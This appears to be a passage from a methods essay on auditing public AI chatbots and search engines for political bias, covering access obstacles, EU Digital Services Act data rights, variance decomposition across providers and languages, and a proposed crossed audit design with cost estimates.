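Many APIs also offer dated versions of a model, which another team can test later. But some model names point to whatever version the company currently uses. Kirgis and colleagues tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October 2025 and compared the results with those from the same 14 openings in August. In August, the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, such as challenging a false belief. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. They argue that changes like this make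 safety testing practically worthless, because a company may deploy something different the next day. That overstates the problem for dated versions, but the app may be running a different version.

The API is also the right place to test some questions. Other companies build products on these models, and people using those products never see the provider's own app. If an auditor wants to know how training affects a model's responses to "gay rights" and "gay agenda", the extra layers in an app make that effect harder to isolate. But search auditors test what an ordinary user of a service would see, and in a comparable audit of chatbots, API results are only a substitute for what users see.

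### Obstacles to testing the public product

Researchers who test the apps often copy and paste messages by hand. Lipphardt and colleagues entered their prompts manually after the services blocked their script for automating chat queries, citing protection against attacks that flood a site with traffic. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants relay every message between ChatGPT and the simulated user.

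Researchers can automate tests of chatbots through the chat interface, but the process is slow. From March to May 2026, Wang and colleagues ran 1,458 test items five times on seven systems, or about 51,000 chat answers. They paused for two hours whenever they reached a service's limit, partly to avoid looking like a bot. They have published their software but warn that terms of service may prevent others from using it, even for research.

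A product may change without notice during a long audit, as Copilot did in 2024, when its blocking of election prompts fell sharply within three months. Sending the same prompt to every system at once keeps the comparison between them fair, but the results still describe the products only as they were at the time.

A company may also give paying users a different model or route their requests differently. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro accounts, and declined to compare providers partly because those subscriptions are not equivalent. The EBU tested free versions, while Kirgis and colleagues paid for ChatGPT Plus. An audit of ChatGPT therefore has to specify which plan it used, a problem that hardly arises with an ordinary search engine.

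### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

European law may eventually make some of this easier. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Act on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

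The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires designated services to give researchers access to data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two routes. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and media pluralism. Article 40(12) lets researchers use data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface without going through the same vetting.

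The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine may not cover every part of it. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to prompts, including by searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, concludes that the designation covers only the part that retrieves information. Vermeulen and Lemoine find that the decision does not clearly separate ChatGPT's functions. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they consider the question open. Answers that ChatGPT writes from its training alone could therefore fall outside the rules.

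The right to public data may also be hard to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot's answer, unlike a post on a social network, doesn't exist until someone asks for it. It is unclear whether the right allows researchers to send thousands of scripted questions. Companies already dispute what counts as public on older platforms, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

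Progress on access to internal data has been slow. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that the application process opened in October 2025 and researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026. One of the first came from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, which wants Google's internal data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overviews. Regulators had not approved any requests by mid-September, according to Bruns. Applicants need a data protection plan and must show that they cannot get the data publicly. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, usually Ireland, makes the final decision.

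If the process starts to work, it could provide evidence that outside tests cannot. Researchers have asked for the results of companies' own A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen users a different version of its product. If OpenAI had tested two system prompts this way, researchers could use its records to measure how much the prompt alone changed the answers.

Comparing providers would still be difficult, because researchers must apply separately for each service and only services on the Commission's list are eligible. Bruns names Google, Bing and ChatGPT as the listed search engines, and Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records no additions between August and mid-October. A researcher comparing ChatGPT with Claude could therefore request internal data about ChatGPT but not Claude.

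## Why studies disagree about the provider's weight, and a design that could settle it

Rönnback and colleagues rank the choice of search engine above wording, language and location, while Amayuelas and colleagues rank the choice of model far below the language of the prompt. The studies measured different things, so these results do not necessarily contradict each other.

| | Search audit | Multilingual study |
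|---|---|---|
| Providers | Four search engines | 11 models from nine developers |
| Languages | Three, each used only in its own country | 16, with location not varied |
| Prompts | Written separately by local specialists | One English set, translated |
| Measure | Ratings of the sites returned | Where a neutral text falls between the model's own arguments for and against |
| Access | Public results pages | Developer interfaces |

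Neither study refutes the other. The search audit would be wrong if switching language changed the credibility of the results more than switching engines did, but the multilingual study has no evidence on that because it did not score any sources. The search audit found unreliable sites on Mojeek, but that doesn't show whether a model's neutral text about democracy leans differently in Arabic than in Japanese.

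Two studies that used the same measure could still disagree, because a factor's share of the variance depends on what the researchers chose to compare.

### Which providers a study includes

Rönnback and colleagues found 0.1 low-credibility results per ten on Bing, 0.3 on Google, 1.9 on Yandex and 2.9 on Mojeek. The variance between the four engines, meaning the average squared distance from their mean, is 1.34. Dropping Yandex and Mojeek lowers it to 0.01, a reduction of more than 99%.

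That calculation also counts all four engines equally, although hardly anyone uses Mojeek. In Europe, Bing and Yandex each have about 4% of the market. If Google has the other 92%, weighting the engines by use gives a variance of 0.10, nearly all of it due to Yandex.

Suppose that the wording of the query adds 0.1 to the variance and nothing else matters. The provider's share could then be almost anything.

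| Engines included | Variance between engines | Provider's share |
|---|---|---|
| All four, counted equally | 1.34 | 93% |
| All except Mojeek, counted equally | 0.65 | 87% |
| Google and Bing, counted equally | 0.01 | 9% |
| All four, weighted by use in Europe | 0.10 | 50% |

Which of these shares to use depends on the question, and none is the single true one. Equal weights suit someone choosing between the four engines who wants to know how much the choice could matter, while weights based on use help explain why the results Europeans actually see differ from one search to the next.

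A study could instead treat its providers as a random sample of all possible providers, but a handful is too few to generalise from. In a simulated example with three models, Kishore (2026), *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, estimates the variance between models at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Researchers can avoid this problem by treating the models as fixed, but their conclusions then cover only the models they tested.

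### Which languages a study includes

Britain, Germany and France should also differ less from one another than 16 languages from nine families do. The multilingual study supports this on gender, the topic closest to the search audit's subject. Averaged over all models, the neutral texts scored 0.39 in German, 0.33 in French and 0.23 in English, while scores across all 16 languages ranged from −0.57 in Hindi to 0.47 in Russian. Adjusted for the number of languages, the variance is 0.007 among the three and 0.114 among all 16.

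The same explanation fails on other topics. Averaged over all 14 topics, the variance is 0.077 among English, German and French and 0.074 among all 16 languages. The three languages differ less than the 16 on ten topics, but they differ so much on immigration and healthcare that the averages are about equal. Some of those gaps may come from the particular prompts used in each language. Still, an audit of the same three countries might well find a larger language effect on immigration than on LGBTIQ+ rights.

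### What the neutral point cannot detect

The neutral-point method compares each model's neutral text with that model's own arguments, so it can miss a provider that shifts all of them in the same direction. For example, if readers rated texts about immigration from −10 (closed borders) to 10 (open borders), raising every rating by the same amount would leave the neutral text just as far from the arguments as before.

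| | Argument against | Neutral text | Argument for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| Chatbot B | −3 | 3 | 9 |

Both neutral texts lie halfway between the chatbot's own two sides, so both get a neutral point of zero. Yet all three of B's texts are three points more favourable to immigration than A's. The method would also miss the effect of a language that shifted all three texts, so it does not necessarily favour language over the provider. But a lean in everything a chatbot writes is what many people mean by bias.

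The multilingual study's other measure, equal help for both sides, does differ a lot between models, about as much as it does between topics. Models that treated the two sides more equally also tended to have neutral points that depended less on language. The correlation was −0.65, but with only 11 models the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to −0.08. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score for equal treatment, at 99.6%, and the smallest language effect. If this reflects how Google trained it, part of what looks like a language effect is within the provider's control.

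### Which factor gets the credit for an interaction

Researchers who rank two factors have to decide how to count their interaction. In the search audit's figures for disinformation-linked sites, the split was roughly half for the engine, a quarter for the wording and a quarter for their interaction. Adding the interaction to the engine's share makes the engine three times as important as the wording, while adding it to the wording's share makes the two equal. Either choice is defensible, because the interaction effect requires both a hostile query and a particular engine.

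Amayuelas and colleagues assigned every interaction involving the model to the model. This favored the provider, whose share of the systematic variance would otherwise fall from 12% to 0.3%. But they also assigned the interaction between language and topic to language, and it makes up 6.42% of all the variance. If they had assigned it to topic, language would have accounted for only 1.01%, less than the 1.43% for everything involving the model. That would be a strange choice, since someone who asks about immigration in another language does get a different text. Still, the claim that language matters five times as much as the model depends on how that interaction is assigned as well as on the data.

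### How many prompts a comparison needs

A small study can also get the ranking wrong by chance. In the multilingual study, 88.02% of the variance lay within cells, mostly because of differences between prompts. Averaging over *n* prompts divides this variance by *n*. For a single language and topic, it takes about 62 prompts to reduce it to the size of the model effect (88.02 / *n* = 1.43).

The study used ten prompts, which leaves noise of 8.8%, about six times the model effect. Comparing Claude and Grok on immigration in Greek with ten prompts each would therefore mostly measure the effect of the prompts chosen. Sending both models the same prompts helps, because any effect a prompt has on both models cancels out. These shared effects are at most 45% of the noise, so at best about 34 prompts would be enough instead of 62.

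Averaging over many cells removes much more noise. A model's overall score averages ten passages in each of 16 languages and 14 topics, or 2,240 in all, which reduces the noise to 0.04%. Amayuelas and colleagues randomly split each cell's ten passages in half, compared the scores of the two halves, and used the result to estimate the reliability of all ten. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.93 for scores averaged over all the models, but only 0.40 for a single model in one language on one topic.

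But averaging also hides differences. Most of the model effect, 1.07 of the 1.43 percentage points, comes from particular combinations of model, language and topic. A model that leans one way on abortion in Polish and the other way on immigration in German can look neutral on average. Averaged over everything, the models account for only 0.04% of the variance, about the same as the remaining noise. The study can therefore show that the overall differences between models are tiny on its scale, but it cannot reliably rank the models.

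### A crossed audit of public chatbots

To settle the disagreement, auditors would need to vary the provider, language, wording and location in the same study, test the products the public uses, and measure more than one kind of difference between answers.

| Factor | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 5 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek |
| Languages | 4 | English, German, Polish and Turkish |
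| Vantage points | 4 | London, Berlin, Warsaw and Istanbul |
| Topics | 20 | Same-sex marriage, abortion, asylum |
| Polarities | 2 | Neutral and negative |
| Wordings | 5 | Different questions with the same purpose |
| Runs | 3 | The same prompt sent again |

The auditors would use the chatbots' public websites with the default settings, including web search where the chatbot normally uses it. DeepSeek belongs on the list because several earlier tests found the largest gaps between providers on questions about China. The auditors should settle the list before collecting data and choose cities where all five services operate.

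The auditors would send every prompt from every city, including Turkish questions from London and English ones from Istanbul, to separate the effect of language from that of location. They would also need to check that each service places the user in the right city, which they could do by asking for a nearby pharmacy in a separate chat and leaving the answer out of the analysis.

#### Writing the prompts

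Native speakers who know the subject would write the prompts, as in the search audit, but they would work from a shared brief. A brief might ask for two versions of a question about whether Germany should let same-sex couples adopt, one in neutral terms and one in the terms opponents use. The writers could use natural wording in their own language while keeping the question's purpose the same. Naming the country would keep a chatbot from inferring it from the language. Each language would have equal numbers of neutral and negative prompts.

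Two people in each language should write prompts independently. If Polish answers lean the same way for both writers, the language is a more likely cause than one writer's choice of words. The writers also need to vary the wording by the right amount. Kishore, writing about instructions for AI graders, warns that rewordings exaggerate the noise if they change the task and hide it if they are nearly identical, and recommends having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before the study begins.

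#### Sending the prompts

Each prompt would start a new chat in a fresh browser profile with memory switched off. The software that Wang and colleagues published can submit the prompt to all the chatbots at the same time by holding every session until all are ready. The auditors could also rotate the runs among several accounts, as Wang and colleagues did. The results would describe what a new user sees, because the accounts would have no history.

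The auditors could spread the three runs over several weeks to find out whether the products change. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, treats changes in the model over time as a separate source of variance, because they look like random noise in a single snapshot. Sending a small set of prompts twice within each run would show how much the answers vary by chance.

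To save money, a study could test only a sample of the combinations. Debevc and colleagues drew their 300 combinations from a possible 134,400, choosing them so that every language and every form of instruction appeared about equally often. But they acknowledge that they cannot identify every interaction from such a sample. That is a serious drawback here, because interactions are central to the dispute over providers.

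#### Scoring the answers

The auditors would score every answer for refusal, stance, framing and the credibility of its sources, and analyse each measure separately. Counting refusals as neutral would make a chatbot that refuses every time look perfectly balanced and stable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) avoids a similar mistake by treating a model's random variation as undefined rather than zero when the model gives fewer than two valid answers.

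Coders who do not know which chatbot wrote an answer should set the standard for scoring. Before they read it, someone would remove the chatbot's name, its typical formatting and any stock phrases that identify it. The coders will still know the language, so if different people code the German and Turkish answers, a difference in their strictness will look like a language effect. Having bilingual coders score answers in both languages would make it possible to measure and correct for this difference.

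Relying on a single AI grader would be risky. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had several language models score the same material and found that, on average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences in the material; for integrity scores, the figure was 13%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the choice of AI judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average rating on a safety benchmark, more than any other source. Differences in how the judges rated particular items accounted for another 16.7%.

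AI graders could still score most of the answers if the auditors checked the AI scores against the human codes separately for each chatbot and language. High overall agreement can hide a bias. In Kishore's simulated example, the AI scores agreed with human ratings very well by the usual standards, but rewarded longer answers more than people did. In a chatbot audit, this bias could favour the company whose chatbot writes the longest answers.

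### The statistical model

Auditors could analyse each measure with a mixed model, a type of regression that combines fixed and random effects. Fixed effects describe the particular chatbots, languages, cities and polarities in the study. Random effects describe topics and wordings, which stand for the many others that the auditors could have chosen. Messing makes the same division, treating models as fixed and test items and prompts as random. For a stance score, the model would be:

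score = *μ* + *C* + *L* + *V* + *Q* + *CL* + *CV* + *CQ* + *LV* + *LQ* + *VQ* + *T* + *TC* + *TL* + *TV* + *TQ* + *TCL* + *W* + *WC* + *WCV* + *e*

| Term | What it measures | Type |
|---|---|---|
| *μ* | The average score | Fixed |
| *C*, *L*, *V*, *Q* | The effects of the chatbot, language, vantage point and polarity | Fixed |
| *CL*, *CV*, *CQ* | Whether the chatbot's effect depends on the language, vantage point or polarity | Fixed |
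| *LV*, *LQ*, *VQ* | Interactions among language, vantage point and polarity | Fixed |
| *T* | The effect of the topic | Random |
| *TC*, *TL*, *TV*, *TQ* | Whether each of the four main effects changes from topic to topic | Random |
| *TCL* | The effect of a particular chatbot in a particular language on a particular topic | Random |
| *W* | The effect of one wording, which belongs to a single language, topic and polarity | Random |
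| *WC* | One chatbot's particular response to one wording | Random |
| *WCV* | Anything else specific to one wording, chatbot and city | Random |
| *e* | Differences between the three runs | Random |

*TCL* is included because the combination of model, language and topic was the largest model-related term in the multilingual study. Because a chatbot either refuses or doesn't, the auditors would analyze refusals with a logistic version of the model, which predicts the odds of a refusal.

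The random terms keep the auditors from overstating their certainty. Each chatbot would give 9,600 answers, but many would respond to the same prompt, so they would not all be independent evidence. Under the model, a gap between two chatbots counts as reliable only if it is large compared with how much it varies across topics and wordings. In Messing's tests on safety and ideology, standard errors that ignored such variation were 53% to 70% too small.

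Shares of variance would still depend on which chatbots and languages the auditors had picked. It would help to report how many points the score changes, on average, when a user switches chatbot, language, city or polarity. The auditors should also give the results with equal weights, with weights based on use, and with each chatbot left out in turn.

### What it would cost

The design would produce 48,000 answers (5 chatbots × 4 languages × 4 vantage points × 20 topics × 2 polarities × 5 wordings × 3 runs). It would require writing 800 prompts, 200 in each language.

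At Wang and colleagues' pace of 1,200 queries a day, collecting one chatbot's 9,600 answers would take eight days, and collecting all 48,000 one after another would take 40 days. It would probably take longer, since Wang and colleagues needed 80 days for a similar number. Free accounts may also have lower limits.

Human coding would take the most work. If each answer takes four minutes to score, having two people score each of the 48,000 answers would take 6,400 hours in total. A balanced sample of 2,400 would take 320 hours and include 120 answers from each chatbot in each language. With 120 answers, a percentage can be off by about nine points in either direction. The auditors could therefore detect large differences within a language from the human scores alone, but would need the AI scores to study smaller ones.

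Before running the full audit, the auditors should run a pilot, as Messing recommends. A pilot with two languages, two cities and four topics, and everything else unchanged, would take 2,400 answers. It would show whether three runs are worthwhile. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that repeated sampling from the same model accounted for between 10% and 34% of the variance, so the auditors can't assume the answers will barely change from run to run.

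If wording matters much more than chance, researchers could replace five wordings and three runs with 15 wordings and one run. They would still collect 48,000 answers, but the writers would have to produce 2,400 prompts instead of 800. Suppose the variance is 10 between wordings and 1 between runs. With five wordings and three runs, the variance of an average is 10/5 + 1/15 = 2.07. With 15 wordings and one run, it is 10/15 + 1/15 = 0.73, about a third as much. Kishore's simulation shows the same pattern for AI graders. Grading each text five times with the same instructions raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while using four differently worded versions of the instructions raised it to 0.84.

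Even the full audit would have too few prompts for some comparisons. If the noise is as large as in the multilingual study, averaging over all 800 prompts would reduce it to about 0.1% of the variance, and averaging over the 200 prompts in one language would reduce it to about 0.4%. But one topic in one language would have only ten prompts, so noise would still be 8.8% of the variance. The audit could therefore show that chatbots generally differ in Polish, but it could not reliably rank them on abortion in Polish unless the differences were very large.

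### Which results would favour each view

The evidence that the provider matters most would be strong if switching chatbots changed several of the measures more than switching language, city or polarity did, and if this held in all four languages. The result should also hold when any one chatbot is excluded. If most of the effect disappeared without DeepSeek, the audit would have found something important about DeepSeek but little about the other four companies.

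A large language effect would be most convincing if the same pattern appeared on all five chatbots and in both writers' prompts. If only one writer's Turkish prompts produced it, that writer's wording would be the likely cause. Polarity would be the strongest factor if moving from neutral to negative terms changed the answers more than switching chatbots or languages did. If location mattered on only one chatbot, the effect would depend on both location and provider, since the user's city would matter only because of how that company treats it.

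Large interactions between the factors would count against any simple ranking of them. If Grok and ChatGPT gave similar answers to neutral questions but opposite answers to hostile ones, the size of the provider effect would depend on how people word their questions. The auditors would then need to report the effect separately for each polarity, because an average would overstate it for neutral questions and understate it for hostile ones.

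The strongest influence could also differ by measure. The provider might affect refusals and sources most, while language affects stance most. That result would fit both the search audit and the multilingual study. To prevent anyone from choosing a favourite measure afterwards, the auditors should decide in advance what size of difference matters on each one, such as half a point on a five-point stance scale. If the estimates are too uncertain to tell whether an effect reaches that size, the audit has not settled the question for that measure.

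### Causes inside the provider

The audit would measure the combined effect of everything a company does between receiving a question and displaying an answer. Wang and colleagues divide this process into nine layers, including account settings and routing, hidden instructions, the model itself, search tools and the processing of the finished answer. Outsiders can control some of these, for instance by using the same type of account or turning off memory. They usually cannot see exactly which version of the model answered, whether the company had placed the account in an experiment, or what a filter removed.

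The audit could not show whether a refusal came from training, a system prompt or a filter. If ChatGPT cited less reliable sources in Polish, the audit could not show whether OpenAI's model had written a poor search query or an outside search company had returned poor results. It also could not show whether anyone at OpenAI intended the difference.

The estimated language effect would have the same limitation. Answers in Turkish might differ because of the Turkish texts in the training data, the people who rated Turkish answers during training, or the Turkish pages that the search tool found. Providers choose much of this, so they could still have considerable influence even if the language effect were large. A large effect would show only that switching to another of the five chatbots does not remove the difference.

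To narrow down the causes, the auditors could send the same 800 prompts through the developer interfaces with search switched on and off, which would show how much search changes the answers there. They could also compare answers from before and after a product update. But a single update can change the model, its instructions and its filters at once, and only the company's records would show which of them changed the answers.
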